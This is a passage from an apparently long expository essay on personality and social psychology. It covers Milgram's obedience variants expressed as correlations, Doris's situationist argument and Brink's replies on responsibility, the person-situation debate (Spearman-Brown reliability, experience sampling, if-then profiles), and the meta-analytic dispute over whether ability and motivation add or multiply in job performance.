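| Size of incentive | Attitude change | 0.36 |
| Being in a hurry | Helping | 0.39 |
| Number of bystanders | Helping | 0.38 |
| Isolation of the victim | Obedience | 0.42 |
| Closeness of the authority | Obedience | 0.36 |

For two groups of equal size and a yes-or-no outcome, the conversion is

r = (p₁ − p₂) / (2√(p(1 − p)))

where p₁ and p₂ are the proportions who obey in each group and p is the proportion overall. Comparing Milgram's baseline with the version in which teachers held the learner's hand gives 0.325 / 0.997, or about 0.33. Squaring this gives the share of variance, about 11 percent. So if a correlation of 0.40 is too small for traits to matter, the most celebrated situations do not matter either. Funder prefers the opposite conclusion, that 0.40 is not small, since a prediction with that correlation is right about 70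 percent of the time where guessing would be right half the time. He adds that a later review put the typical effect in social psychology experiments at only 0.21.

Expressing the situation's effect as a correlation works as a reply to the critics, because it holds situations to their own standard. It is much weaker as a measurement of how strong situations are, because the result depends on which versions of the experiment are compared. Comparing the version in which someone else gives the shocks with the version in which the teacher chooses the voltage gives a correlation of 0.90, or 81 percent of the variance. Comparing versions with and without the learner's cries gives 0.03. These numbers all come from the same laboratory, and none of them is *the* effect of the situation on obedience. Correlations for traits depend on the sample in the same way.

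### Obeyers and refusers

In the baseline version, 25 people obeyed and 15 refused in nominally the same situation. Much less is known about why individuals responded differently than about why obedience varied between versions. Sex apparently made no difference. In the pooled data 65 percent of women obeyed and 42 percent of men, but Milgram tested women only in a version where most men also obeyed, and the difference disappeared once Haslam and colleagues allowed for that. In 1966 Milgram and his former assistant Alan Elms reported that 20 obeyers scored higher on average than 20 refusers on a questionnaire about authoritarian attitudes. This suggests some role for character, though they gave the questionnaire after the experiment, which may have affected the answers.

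The situation also differed slightly between participants. Tape recordings show that the experimenter often went beyond the four set phrases, so some participants who obeyed may have faced more pressure than some who refused.

Researchers also disagree about why people obeyed. Milgram thought that a person facing an authority can stop acting autonomously and become its instrument. Haslam and Reicher (2012), in *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity*, argue that people follow authorities they identify with and who present the act as worthy. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (2025) cites two results against this view. Experts judged that participants in one of the versions with the most obedience would identify more with the learner than with the experimenter, and people obeyed just as often when researchers presented the task as a commercial marketing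 test. If the situation suspends a person's values, their obedience is due to circumstance, but if they obey because of those values, it is due partly to character.

### Did they believe it?

All of this assumes that the participants thought the shocks were real. Milgram reported that nearly all of them did. The men in the first experiment rated the pain of the last shocks at an average of 13.4 on a 14-point scale. Haslam and colleagues are less sure, citing apparent scepticism among many participants and notes by Milgram himself suggesting that people found some versions hard to take seriously.

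Visible distress is weaker evidence than it seems that Milgram's participants believed the shocks were real. In *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments* (Slater, Antley and colleagues, 2006), people gave shocks to a computer-generated woman. They knew that neither she nor the shocks were real, but those who could see and hear her still tended to respond physiologically and behaviourally as if she were.

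Disbelief could change the figures a good deal. If 10 of the 40 people in the baseline version had seen through the deception and all 10 carried on, then only 15 of the 30 believers obeyed, which is 50 percent instead of 62.5. Disbelief could also distort comparisons between versions. If people found it easier to doubt a voice from the next room than a man whose hand they were holding, some of the drop from 62.5 to 30 percent would reflect a difference in belief rather than in willingness to obey. The size of this effect is unknown because nobody included belief in the analysis, but it seems unlikely to explain all the differences in the table. The version with rebellious peers used the same cries from the next room as the baseline, and 36 of 40 people refused, although the peers' protests may have made the shocks more convincing as well as easier to refuse.

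### The argument against robust traits

Gilbert Harman drew a larger conclusion in 1999, arguing that there may be no such thing as character in the ordinary sense, and John Doris developed a related case in *Lack of Character* (2002). Brink's *Situationism, Responsibility, and Fair Opportunity* sets out Doris's argument as follows. On the ordinary view, a compassionate person acts compassionately across the many different situations that call for it. If compassion this robust were common, minor changes in circumstances would make little difference to how many people help. But minor changes make a large difference, so robust compassion must be rare.

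The argument relies on both Milgram's work and an experiment by John Darley and Daniel Batson, in which seminary students on their way to give a talk passed a man slumped in a doorway. Of those told they were early, 63 percent helped, compared with 45 percent of those who were on time and 10 percent of those who were late. Doris accepts that people are stable over time in similar situations, but his view leaves them with only narrow traits, such as being helpful when not in a hurry.

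The experiments tested different people in each condition, but they still allow some conclusions about consistency within a person. By the same reasoning as with Milgram's versions, a fall from 63 to 10 percent means that at least 53 percent of such students would help when early and walk past when late, if the percentages hold generally. But a robust trait concerns behaviour across many situations, not just two, so testing for one would require observing the same people in all of them.

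Brink's main reply is that a trait includes what a person notices in a situation, how they understand it and what they feel, as well as a tendency to behave in a certain way. The late seminarians may have seen a conflict between helping the man in the doorway and keeping a promise to people who were waiting. One trait can also mask another, so a teacher who trembles while pressing the switch may be compassionate but more strongly deferential to authority. This is plausible for the trembling teachers, but if any failure to help can count as masked compassion, calling someone compassionate no longer helps predict what they will do. Brink grants that people may have to act on a trait often enough to count as having it, and that how often is unclear.

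He also suggests that virtue may simply be rare. More than a third of the participants in the baseline version refused to go to the end, and 15 percent stopped as soon as the learner protested and asked to be let out. Few people thought real virtue was more common than that. A defender of character can easily accept this reply, since Aristotle did not expect most people to be virtuous, but must then concede much of what Doris claims about everyone else. A single decision to refuse or obey also does not establish whether a person has robust virtue. Some of the 28 people who refused to hold the learner's hand down would presumably have obeyed from the next room.

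Other critics doubt the experiments. One of the situationists' favourite examples was a study by Alice Isen and Paula Levin, in which nearly everyone who had just found a dime in a public telephone helped a stranger pick up dropped papers, and almost nobody else did. Two other teams repeated the study in the 1970s and found no such effect. This weakens the situationist argument, which depends on circumstances as trivial as finding a dime changing behaviour. The insistent scientist in Milgram's experiments was hardly a trivial circumstance. Milgram's findings have fared better, although accounts differ. Brink writes that they held up in numerous replications, while Haslam and colleagues call the attempts mixed.

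### Competence, control and blame

Even if character explains less than people think, those who went to 450 volts might still be to blame. Brink and Nelkin (2013), in *Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility*, hold that blame is fair only if a person had a fair opportunity to avoid doing wrong. They divide this opportunity into a condition on the agent and a condition on the circumstances. The first, *normative competence*, is the ability to recognise that an act is wrong and to act on that recognition. The second, *situational control*, is freedom from coercion and similar pressure. A person with a severe mental illness may lack normative competence, while someone who drives a getaway car because a gang has threatened a relative has that competence but lacks situational control.

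Brink applies the scheme to Milgram's participants and finds no excuse of either kind. The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code excuses people who give in to a threat that a person of reasonable firmness could not have resisted. The experimenter made no threat, and the men in the first experiment knew they could keep their $4.50 whatever happened. The experimenter's statement "You have no other choice" was false, as participants found out if they refused to continue.

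As for competence, Brink argues that failing to use an ability does not show that someone lacks it, just as a good golfer may miss an easy putt. To find out whether people could have refused, he says, we should ask what they would have done in slightly different circumstances. He points to the low figures for teachers who held the learner's hand or chose the voltage themselves. The second example is weak evidence, because declining to hurt someone when nobody insists is different from defying a person who does. The condition with rebellious peers is better evidence, because the experimenter still gave the orders and 90 percent of participants defied them.

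Brink and Nelkin's two conditions may be incomplete. Husak (2025) argues in *Is Fair Opportunity a Comprehensive Theory of Responsibility?* that Brink's theory cannot account for people who do not know they are doing wrong. A participant who trusted the experimenter's assurance that the shocks caused no lasting damage, and concluded that science justified the pain, may have been fully able to reason about right and wrong and under no threat. Many people would still blame this participant less than one who thought the learner was dying.

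Brink and Nelkin describe two ways competence and control could combine. They may be independent, each with its own threshold, so that falling below either one excuses a person. Or they may interact, so that the competence a person needs depends on the pressure. In that case, how much a situation excuses depends on the person in it. Adolescents, for example, are generally less able than adults to resist their peers, so the same group pressure might excuse a 15-year-old but not a 40-year-old.

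Both conditions come in degrees, and Brink and Nelkin conclude that responsibility does too. American criminal law mostly recognises only full excuses and leaves partial ones to sentencing. Brink and Nelkin would prefer a third verdict, guilty but partially responsible. Brink also treats deserved punishment as proportional to wrongdoing multiplied by responsibility, so a person with a full excuse deserves none, however great the harm.

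Milgram's percentages don't show how hard it was to refuse. Obedience of 62.5 percent shows that the pressure was effective, but many people also join in wrongdoing when refusing would be easy. Still, one participant went to 450 volts when free to choose any voltage, and 25 did so when an experimenter insisted. It is hard to believe that all 26 deserve exactly the same blame, even if none had an excuse that a court would accept.

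## How much everyday behaviour varies within one person

Milgram saw each participant only once, so he could not tell whether someone who defied the experimenter would also stand up to a bullying boss. Other psychologists have followed the same people through many situations and disagreed for decades about what they found. This person-situation debate began in earnest in 1968, when Walter Mischel published *Personality and Assessment*.

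Mischel reviewed studies that compared scores on personality tests with what people did, for example whether people who scored high on introversion spent more time alone. Macmillan's *The Social-Cognitive Approach*, a textbook chapter, puts the average correlation at about 0.30, which means the scores accounted for about 9 percent of the variance in behaviour. Mischel also reviewed studies that compared people's behaviour in different situations. Fleeson notes in *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (2004) that these correlations were no higher than about 0.3 to 0.4, so the most talkative person at a party is unlikely to be the most talkative person in a seminar. The first result might only mean that the tests were poor, but the second is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on test scores.

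Trait researchers had treated changes in a person's behaviour from one situation to the next as error, but Mischel thought psychology should explain them. His book also asked psychologists to study how people interpret their own experience, as Schneider (1982) points out in *Interactional Psychology and Organizational Behavior*, although critics took him to be saying that situations control behaviour.

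### Adding up many acts

In 1979 Seymour Epstein replied that a single act is a poor measure of a person, just as a single exam question is of a student. A clerk may keep quiet about one error because of a headache or a ringing phone. These chance influences tend to cancel out over many errors.

A formula gives the size of the effect. Suppose that people's scores on any one act have a variance of 1, and that any two acts have a correlation of r. The sum of k acts then has a variance of k + k(k − 1)r, and two separate sums of k acts have a covariance of k²r. (Covariance measures how far two quantities vary together.) Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the correlation between the two sums, which psychologists call the reliability of the total:

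reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

This is the Spearman-Brown formula, which dates from the early twentieth century. If single acts correlate at only 0.10, it gives the following results.

| Acts in the total | Reliability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.53 |
| 50 | 0.85 |

For the same people and the same behaviour, lasting differences between individuals therefore account for 10 percent of the variance in single acts and 85 percent of the variance in totals of 50 acts.

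Under the same assumptions, even someone who knew each person's long-run average exactly would predict a single act with a correlation of only √0.10, or about 0.32. A correlation of 0.30 between a test and a single act could therefore come from a nearly perfect test, or from a poor test and a more predictable act.

Mischel and Philip Peake tested Epstein's argument on 63 students at Carleton College. The students had helped to choose what counted as conscientious behaviour in places such as the classroom, the dormitory and the library. Krahe reports in *Situation cognition and coherence in personality* that the study covered 19 such behaviours, each observed on between 2 and 12 occasions. Averaging over occasions raised the correlation of a behaviour with itself at other times from 0.29 to 0.65, but raised the correlation between different behaviours only from 0.08 to 0.13. A student who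 was careful about one thing tended to stay careful about it, but was only slightly more likely than other students to be careful about the rest.

Mischel and Peake seem to go too far in concluding that psychologists should give up the idea of consistency across situations. If 19 behaviours correlate at 0.13 on average, their total has a respectable reliability of about 0.74 by the Spearman-Brown formula. Conscientiousness in general can therefore be real and measurable, yet nearly useless for predicting a single act, such as whether a particular student will return a library book.

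### Shares for persons, situations and their interaction

Norman Endler and J. McVicker Hunt tried to measure the shares of persons and situations directly in the 1960s. Their questionnaire, the S-R Inventory of Anxiousness, described situations and asked people how strongly they would react in each, such as whether their heart would beat faster. An analysis of variance then divided the variation in their answers among persons, situations, kinds of reaction and the interactions between them. Persons accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation, according to *Trait and other sources of variance in the S-R inventory of anxiousness* (1975). Violato (1988) notes in *Interactionism in Psychology and Education* that the interaction between person and situation typically accounted for more than either one alone.

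Kenneth Bowers used studies of this kind in 1973 to argue that both sides of the debate were wrong. In the studies he collected, persons accounted for an average of about 13 percent of the variance, situations for about 10 percent and their interaction for about 21 percent. Together, the three accounted for less than half of the variance. Whether persons or situations account for more depends on how the interaction is assigned. Adding it to the persons' share gives 34 percent against 10 for situations, while adding it to the situations' share gives 31 percent against 13 for persons.

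The small share for persons in the anxiety studies is compatible with the inventory's reliability of 0.95. The inventory combined 11 situations with 14 kinds of reaction, and by the Spearman-Brown formula a total of 154 answers reaches 0.95 when single answers correlate at only 0.11. There is still good reason to distrust the small share. The 1975 article objects to including variance from situations and kinds of reaction in the total against which the persons' share is measured. Almost everyone would be more anxious on a cliff ledge than at a desk, so adding the ledge to the questionnaire would shrink the persons' share without making people any more alike.

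*The appropriateness of using the S-R Inventory of Anxiousness to measure sources of variability* raises two further problems. Endler and Hunt did not choose the situations at random, and their analysis did not clearly separate the person from the kind of reaction. If one person sweats when anxious and another feels sick, the analysis does not count this as a difference between persons, although it is one. People also reported how they thought they would react, which may differ from how they would react in the actual situation.

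Violato's main complaint is that a large interaction explains nothing by itself. It shows that people respond differently to different situations, but not who will respond to what, or why. A useful theory has to predict the pattern in advance.

Bowers also argued for a second kind of "interaction", in which people partly create their situations by choosing their surroundings and interpreting them in their own way. As Schneider describes the argument, experimenters adjust their conditions until they produce an effect, assign people to those conditions and then credit the situation with the result. In ordinary life, a timid clerk might have avoided the harsh manager altogether. This is a reasonable objection to using experimental effects to measure how much situations matter in daily life. But no such percentage measures this kind of interaction, because an analysis of variance treats the person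 and the situation as separate causes, so the 21 percent is no evidence for it. Violato blames much of the confusion in the debate on researchers who used the two meanings of "interaction" interchangeably.

### Reports several times a day

Questionnaires about imagined situations were a poor substitute for observing people's daily lives. In experience sampling, people carry a device or a set of forms and report what they are doing or feeling many times a day. *Temporal Stability and Cross Situational*, an early experience-sampling study from the University of Illinois, covered 42 people on 3,512 occasions. People's single responses were inconsistent, but their averages over many occasions were stable.

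William Fleeson used the method to measure how widely one person's behaviour varies. In the three studies he describes in *Toward a Structure- and Process-Integrated Trait as Density Distributions*, students reported on their behaviour about five times a day for two to three weeks. They rated how well certain words described how they were acting at the time. The words related to five broad traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and intellect.

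The typical student regularly showed nearly every level of every trait. Each student's reports varied more around their own average than the averages varied between students. Ratings of behaviour varied as much as ratings of emotion, which most people consider temporary. Yet students' averages were stable, typically correlating at about 0.9 between one week and another.

The Spearman-Brown formula shows how both findings can be true. Five reports a day make 35 a week, and averages of 35 reports correlate at 0.9 if single reports correlate at about 0.2. A correlation of 0.2 between single reports means that 20 percent of the variance lies between people and 80 percent within them, so a typical person's reports spread about twice as widely as people's averages do. This fits the earlier research summarised in *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* (Bauditz, Gander and colleagues,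 2026), which found that between 18 and 33 percent of the variance was between people.

Fleeson concluded that both sides of the debate had been right, because traits predict a person's average behaviour over a few weeks very well but predict poorly what that person will do at a given moment.

These shares vary between studies. *How do personality traits manifest in daily life of older adults?* found that differences between people accounted for 31 to 55 percent of the variance in behaviour and 54 to 67 percent of the variance in experiences such as feeling nervous. The older adults' weekly averages for experiences were as stable as those of Fleeson's students. Bauditz and colleagues found between-person shares of 48 to 58 percent in a large sample of adults under 41. The studies used different questions as well as different people, so we cannot tell from these figures whether older people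 are steadier than students.

Self-reports may also exaggerate how much behaviour changes. Someone who has just had bad news may tick "quiet" because they feel low, even if a colleague would have noticed no difference. Fleeson and Patrick Gallagher later pooled studies that also relied on self-reports, in which people described their behaviour over the previous half hour. *How Stable, Really?* reports that behaviour again varied more within people than between them, and that people's scores on ordinary trait questionnaires generally predicted their average behaviour.

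### The state-trait equation

Psychologists call behaviour at a given moment a state, to distinguish it from a lasting trait. The simplest account of how the two are related is a sum:

behaviour = trait + response to the situation + error

The trait is the person's long-run average. The response is how far a given kind of situation usually moves the person from that average, and the error is whatever is left. If a clerk's talkativeness averages 4 on a scale of 1 to 7, and team lunches usually raise it by 1.5, then a rating of 6 at today's lunch leaves an error of 0.5. *Investigating the association between social interactions and personality states dynamics* describes the same idea in terms of a constant force acting together with varying forces from the situation.

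Estimating a trait by averaging behaviour relies on the person continuing to meet the same mix of situations. A clerk who moves from a job with daily team lunches to one spent alone in an archive will become less talkative on average, even if the clerk's disposition hasn't changed. Fleeson's students probably had much the same timetable from one week to the next, so their averages may have been stable partly because their circumstances were.

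Fleeson found evidence that within-person variation in extraversion, which is part of the error term, reflects more than careless ratings and passing moods. Students acted more or less extraverted depending on cues such as the time of day and how many other people were present, and some reacted to these cues more strongly than others. How much a student's behaviour varied was also a stable characteristic of that student.

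Person and situation may interact, since lunch could make one clerk talkative and another withdrawn. *Whole Trait Theory* (Fleeson and Jayawickreme, 2014) therefore proposes that a trait consists of both a distribution of states and the mechanisms that make a person react to situations in a particular way.

### If-then profiles

Mischel had earlier argued mainly that traits were weak, but in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, Mischel and Shoda (1995) claimed that averaging a person's behaviour discards some of the best evidence of personality. They compared averaging to studying only climate. San Francisco is generally cooler than Los Angeles, but knowing this does little to help someone forecast tomorrow's weather or explain how weather works.

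Their evidence came from a residential summer camp for children aged 7 to 13, where observers recorded behaviour over six weeks, for an average of 167 hours per child. Earlier studies had usually defined situations by place or activity, such as the dining hall or woodwork. These researchers first asked children and staff to describe other children, and noted the conditions they attached, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". Two distinctions recurred: whether the encounter was pleasant or unpleasant, and whether it was with an adult or another child. The researchers used these to choose five situations: teasing or threats from another child, a friendly approach from another child, praise from an adult, a warning from an adult, and temporary exclusion from an activity by an adult.

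For each situation, the researchers measured how far each child was above or below the average for all the children, which removed the situation's general effect. They then divided each child's encounters into two sets and made a profile of the five scores from each set. If the ups and downs in a profile were only noise, a child's two profiles should be unrelated on average.

Child 9 was far more verbally aggressive than the other children when an adult gave a warning, but less aggressive than average when another child made a friendly approach. Child 28 was most aggressive, compared with the others, when approached in a friendly way, and not particularly aggressive when warned. The correlation between each child's two profiles was 0.89 for Child 9 and 0.49 for Child 28.

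With only five situations, a correlation of 0.49 for one child could easily be chance. The averages over all the children are better evidence. They were 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for friendly or helpful talk, all statistically distinguishable from zero. When the researchers used only the three unpleasant situations, the profiles were about as stable for verbal aggression (0.48) and compliance (0.45), but those for whining and friendly talk were no longer reliably stable. So some children evidently had their own characteristic ways of responding to a warning from an adult and teasing from another child, though the evidence is much stronger for verbal aggression and compliance than for behaviour in general.

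This changes how to read the 21 percent in Bowers's review. Suppose two children are equally aggressive overall, but one is aggressive only when teased and the other only when warned. If the two situations provoke the same amount of aggression on average, the interaction between child and situation accounts for all of the variance. But if each child does the same thing week after week, that interaction consists entirely of the children's dispositions, because a disposition to hit back when teased is as much a part of someone's character as a general tendency to hit people.

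Only repeated observation can show whether an interaction between person and situation is a disposition in this sense. If a child is observed just once in each situation, a characteristic response to teasing can't be distinguished from the effect of a bad afternoon. This is why the researchers needed so many hours of observation. It is also why the percentage of variation assigned to person-by-situation interaction in a single round of questionnaires can't simply be attributed to character.

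The profiles may also help to explain why people feel more consistent than the correlations suggest. Mischel and Shoda went back to the Carleton students and compared those who thought they were consistently conscientious with those who did not. The first group behaved no more consistently across situations, but their if-then profiles had an average stability of nearly 0.5, while the second group's profiles had almost no stability.

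### The situation and the person's view of it

The observers at the camp could see whether an adult had warned a child. In most experience-sampling studies, researchers know about a situation only from the person in it. If people report acting nervously in meetings they rate as hostile, they may attend more hostile meetings than others do, or they may see hostility where others would not. Bauditz and colleagues call the first possibility *contact* and the second *construal*.

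Researchers have tried several ways to separate a situation from a person's perception of it. Some asked outsiders to rate written descriptions of the situation, though the person who wrote the description had already chosen what to mention. Others asked people who were present to rate it. *Situation Change* (Rauthmann and Sherman, 2016) presents preliminary data from participants who wore small video cameras that recorded their situations.

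Bauditz and colleagues used two designs. In the first, which held social contact roughly constant, groups of three or four students who did not know one another met online once a week for six weeks to discuss set topics, some friendly and some controversial. The 186 students in the final sample repeatedly rated their behaviour, their feelings and their view of the situation, including how positive, sociable or demanding it was. In the second, 1,596 people in Germany, Austria and Switzerland sent in 72,211 reports from daily life, in which they rated the situation and recorded whom they were with, where they were and what they were doing.

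Even with contact held roughly constant, students tended to describe themselves as more extraverted and agreeable during discussions they saw as more positive than they usually did. The pattern of links across the 40 combinations of trait and perception that the two studies shared was very similar, with a correlation of 0.89. The links were about equally strong in both studies, though most were weak. Bauditz and colleagues conclude that construal is the main source of the links between situations and behaviour. That goes a little beyond the evidence, because conversations on a set topic can still differ, and one group may have had a pleasant evening while another quarrelled.

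The facts of the situation also mattered. Of 450 tests of whether a link changed with company, place or activity, 158 were statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. Company made the most difference and activity the least. Some links changed direction. When people were working, those who felt there was more to be done than usual also described themselves as more conscientious. When they were relaxing, those who felt this way described themselves as less conscientious, perhaps because they were putting off the work. Averaging over both settings could make this feeling look unrelated to conscientiousness.

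These results make "response to the situation" an awkward term in the state-trait equation because how a person sees a situation depends partly on their character, as in Lewin's formula. The ratings also don't show whether the view of the situation or the behaviour came first. An irritable clerk may rate a meeting as hostile and their own behaviour as quarrelsome, so the two ratings will rise together even if everyone else at the meeting was polite.

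## Whether ability and motivation add or multiply at work

The debate about persons and situations was mostly about the size of the shares. Psychologists who study people at work have argued instead about how two causes combine, and the rule they usually teach resembles the product in Heider's account of "can" and "try":

Performance = Ability × Motivation

Norman Maier proposed that ability and motivation multiply in a 1955 book on industrial psychology, and Victor Vroom built the idea into a theory of work motivation in 1964. Heider described how people explain performance, whereas Maier and Vroom made a claim about performance itself. Ability is a capacity, but motivation is harder to classify because it depends partly on character and partly on circumstances such as pay, goals and deadlines.

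If ability and motivation multiply, ability matters more among people who are trying hard. If they add, ability makes the same difference however motivated people are, and it can compensate for low motivation. Suppose one clerk scores 6 for ability and 2 for motivation, and another scores 4 for both. Adding gives both clerks 8, but multiplying gives the first 12 and the second 16. An employer who believes ability and motivation multiply should look for applicants who are reasonably strong in both, which leaves fewer to choose from.

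### The evidence from 40 samples

The idea that performance is the product of ability and motivation was popular long before anyone had tested it thoroughly. Van Iddekinge, Aguinis and colleagues (2018), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Interactive, Additive, and Relative Effects of Cognitive Ability*, searched more than 3,000 studies and found 57 with suitable measures of ability, motivation and performance. None of the 57 had published all the figures needed to test for an interaction, so the team asked the original researchers for the data. They ended up with 55 samples (11,283 people) for comparing ability with motivation and 40 samples (8,507 people) for testing the interaction.

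Ability correlated with performance at 0.44 and motivation at 0.29, after corrections for unreliable measures and for the narrow range of people in the samples. The two were almost unrelated to each other (0.07). A prediction that added them correlated with performance at 0.56, and including their product raised this only to 0.58. Van Iddekinge and colleagues divided the explained variance among ability, motivation and their interaction, with the following results in percent.

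| Setting | Ability | Motivation | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All samples | 60.1 | 30.5 | 9.4 |
| On the job | 36.1 | 46.9 | 17.0 |
| In training | 76.5 | 13.2 | 10.3 |
| Laboratory tasks | 69.0 | 28.7 | 2.3 |

They concluded that the effects are additive, since the separate effects of ability and motivation accounted for about 91 percent of the explained variance in job performance and their interaction for 9 percent. But those figures pool all three settings, and the interaction's share was 17 percent for people doing their jobs.

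Not all of the 9 percent supports Vroom. A share of variance can't be negative, so an interaction adds to it whether ability matters more or less among motivated people. Apparent interactions that are due to chance add to it too. In 67 separate analyses, the effect of ability was clearly larger at high motivation than at low in 23, clearly smaller in 17, and about the same in 27. Smaller samples also tended to show larger interactions, as expected if some were due to chance. On average, the effect of ability rose only from 0.22 standard deviations of performance per standard deviation of ability among people with low motivation to 0.25 among people with high motivation.

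### A product that looks like a sum

Vancouver, Carlson and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting Moderated Multiple Regression*, accepted the numbers but disputed the conclusion drawn from them. The usual test fits a sum of ability and motivation, then adds their product and measures how much the prediction improves. The researchers argued that this test can detect an interaction but usually can't show whether ability and motivation also have effects independent of each other, and that the improvement doesn't measure the size of the joint effect.

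In a hypothetical example, four clerks each have a different combination of ability (4 or 6) and motivation (4 or 6). The number of accounts each clerk checks in a day equals their ability multiplied by their motivation.

| | Motivation 4 | Motivation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Ability 4 | 16 | 24 |
| Ability 6 | 24 | 36 |

The mean output is 25 accounts. High ability raises output by 5 and low ability lowers it by 5, and motivation has the same effect. Adding these effects to the mean predicts outputs of 15, 25, 25 and 35, each wrong by only 1 account. The variance is 25 for ability, 25 for motivation and 1 for their interaction. The interaction therefore makes up 1 part in 51, or 2 percent, of the variance, and the other 98 percent is additive even though ability and motivation multiply in this office.

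The general formula takes only a few lines. Suppose ability and motivation are independent, with the same mean m and the same standard deviation s. (The standard deviation is the square root of the variance.) Write ability as m + a and motivation as m + b, where a and b are a person's distances from the two means. Then

performance = (m + a)(m + b) = m² + ma + mb + ab

The term m² is the same for everyone. The terms ma and mb each have a variance of m²s², and the interaction ab has a variance of s⁴. The interaction's share is therefore

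s⁴ / (2m²s² + s⁴) = s² / (2m² + s²)

With s fixed at 1, the share depends only on how far the average person is from zero.

| Mean (m) | Values in a two-level example | Interaction's share |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 and 6 | 2% |
| 2 | 1 and 3 | 11% |
| 1 | 0 and 2 | 33% |
| 0 | −1 and 1 | 100% |

The row for m = 1 is the most surprising. Half the clerks have no ability and half have no motivation, so only the quarter who have both achieve anything. Although both causes are necessary, ability and motivation each account for a third of the variance, leaving only a third for the interaction. A large additive share can therefore come from a multiplying mechanism as well as an adding one, so it doesn't tell us which is at work.

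The difference between the rules matters when someone predicts behaviour outside the range of the data. An employer who fits a sum to the first four clerks will predict an output of 25, the office average, for a newcomer with an ability of 10 and no motivation. With a product, the employer would predict that the newcomer will check no accounts.

### The reply

Vancouver and colleagues made much the same point by simulation. *Assessing and Interpreting Interaction Effects*, a reply to the criticism by Van Iddekinge, Aguinis and colleagues, reports that the simulation gave 1,000 imaginary cases two scores, each with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and multiplied them. A sum of the two scores accounted for 98 percent of the variance in the product. The formula also gives 98 percent, because the mean is five standard deviations above zero, as in the clerks' office.

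The two sides mean different things by multiplication. Van Iddekinge and colleagues say that the simulation should have used only the part of the product that a sum cannot predict. When they generated data this way, the usual test correctly assigned all the variance to the interaction. But that part is the term ab, which is equivalent to setting m = 0. In that case, more ability makes people with below-average motivation perform worse, and people who are low on both do as well as people who are high on both. Van Iddekinge and colleagues rightly call this unrealistic for work, but Vroom's theory never implied it, because when both factors are positive, raising either one raises the product.

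They also answered a thought experiment by Vancouver and colleagues, who imagined a strong man who doesn't lift a barbell because he is busy with video games, and another man who can't lift it because he is paralysed. Multiplying ability by motivation correctly gives zero for both. They replied that firms don't hire people with no physical ability for heavy work, and that employees with no motivation tend to resign or get fired. This is a good reason to use a sum when choosing among ordinary applicants. But it isn't evidence that ability and motivation actually add, because a product would look like a sum in a workforce that lacks people with no ability or no motivation.

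Van Iddekinge and colleagues then applied the test their critics recommended, fitting the whole model at once and checking whether the product term was statistically significant. It was significant in only 7 of 69 analyses, and in the predicted direction in 5 of those. Chance alone would produce about 3 or 4 significant results.

Most of the samples were too small to show whether ability and motivation add or multiply. They averaged 215 people, and ability and motivation together explained about 10 percent of the variance in performance. Van Iddekinge and colleagues calculated that 159 people would usually be enough to detect an interaction that raised the explained variance to 15 percent. But if performance is the product of ability and motivation, and the average worker is five standard deviations above zero on both, the interaction would raise it only to about 10.2 percent. Detecting that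 reliably would take roughly 3,500 people. Even at two standard deviations above zero, it would take more than 500. Most of the 69 analyses would therefore have come out non-significant whether ability and motivation add or multiply.

A few larger datasets exist. One of the 69 analyses covered 9,396 people in pilot training and detected no interaction, though people who reach pilot training are probably all able and keen. *Role of Mental Abilities and Conscientiousness in Explaining College Grades* (Cucina, Byle and Burtnick, 2025) used data on more than 35,000 Americans who took many ability tests in high school around 1960 and later reported their college grades. It used conscientiousness as a proxy for motivation. The effect of ability on grades was 0.19 among students low in conscientiousness, 0.20 among those in the middle and 0.21 among those high in it. This tiny interaction was statistically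 significant because the sample was so large, although the article's abstract describes it as non-significant.

The pattern is in the direction Vroom predicted. But if grades were exactly the product of ability and conscientiousness, the effect of ability would be proportional to conscientiousness. Since that effect grows by only a twentieth per standard deviation of conscientiousness, the average student would have to be about 20 standard deviations above zero conscientiousness. This can't be ruled out, because nobody knows what zero conscientiousness would be, but it means that a product and a sum predict almost the same grades.

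### Where zero is

Psychological tests rarely have a meaningful zero. A score of 0 on an intelligence test means that someone got every question wrong, which is not the same as having no intelligence. This matters because moving the zero changes how much of a product looks like a sum. For example,

A + M + AM = (A + 1)(M + 1) − 1

The left-hand side looks like a mixture in which ability (A) and motivation (M) have separate effects as well as a joint one. The right-hand side is a pure product, apart from a constant, with each scale starting one unit lower. Busemeyer and Jones's *Analysis of Multiplicative Combination Rules* shows that anyone can rearrange the equation this way whenever the product term is not zero. It therefore makes no sense to ask how much of the effect is joint without knowing where zero is on each scale.

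Vancouver and colleagues are therefore right that the usual test can't settle whether ability and motivation add or multiply. But the reply is also right that a significant product term wouldn't justify attributing everything to their joint effect, because the term would also be significant if they had both separate and joint effects.

### Changing the scale of performance

Whether a researcher finds an interaction also depends on how performance is measured. The four clerks' outputs of 16, 24, 24 and 36 show an interaction, but it disappears on a logarithmic scale, because raising ability from 4 to 6 multiplies output by 1.5 at either level of motivation. A measure can also create an interaction. If true performance is a sum with the values 2, 3, 3 and 4, but the score doubles with each one-point increase, the scores are 4, 8, 8 and 16, and ability and motivation will appear to interact.

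Busemeyer and Jones point out that speed and accuracy are both reasonable measures of how well someone does a task, but usually don't rise in proportion to each other. They therefore can't both be evenly spaced measures of the same underlying performance, and one may show an interaction when the other does not. Supervisors' ratings have a similar problem, since the step from "poor" to "fair" may not be as large as the step from "good" to "excellent".

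Uneven scales for ability or motivation can also mislead. In an example from Busemeyer and Jones, performance depends only on motivation, but the motivation score rises with the square root of actual motivation and is correlated with the ability score. The product of the two scores then helps to predict performance, although ability has no effect on it.

A crossover, in which ability raised performance at one level of motivation and lowered it at another, would remain after any such change of scale. Crossovers seem unlikely when motivation means effort and performance means output, but they are quite likely when motivation has a direction. Better bookkeeping skills would help an honest clerk find and report errors, but would help a dishonest one hide them. If performance is measured by the number of errors reported, willingness could then have a meaningful negative value, and the interaction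 could be large.

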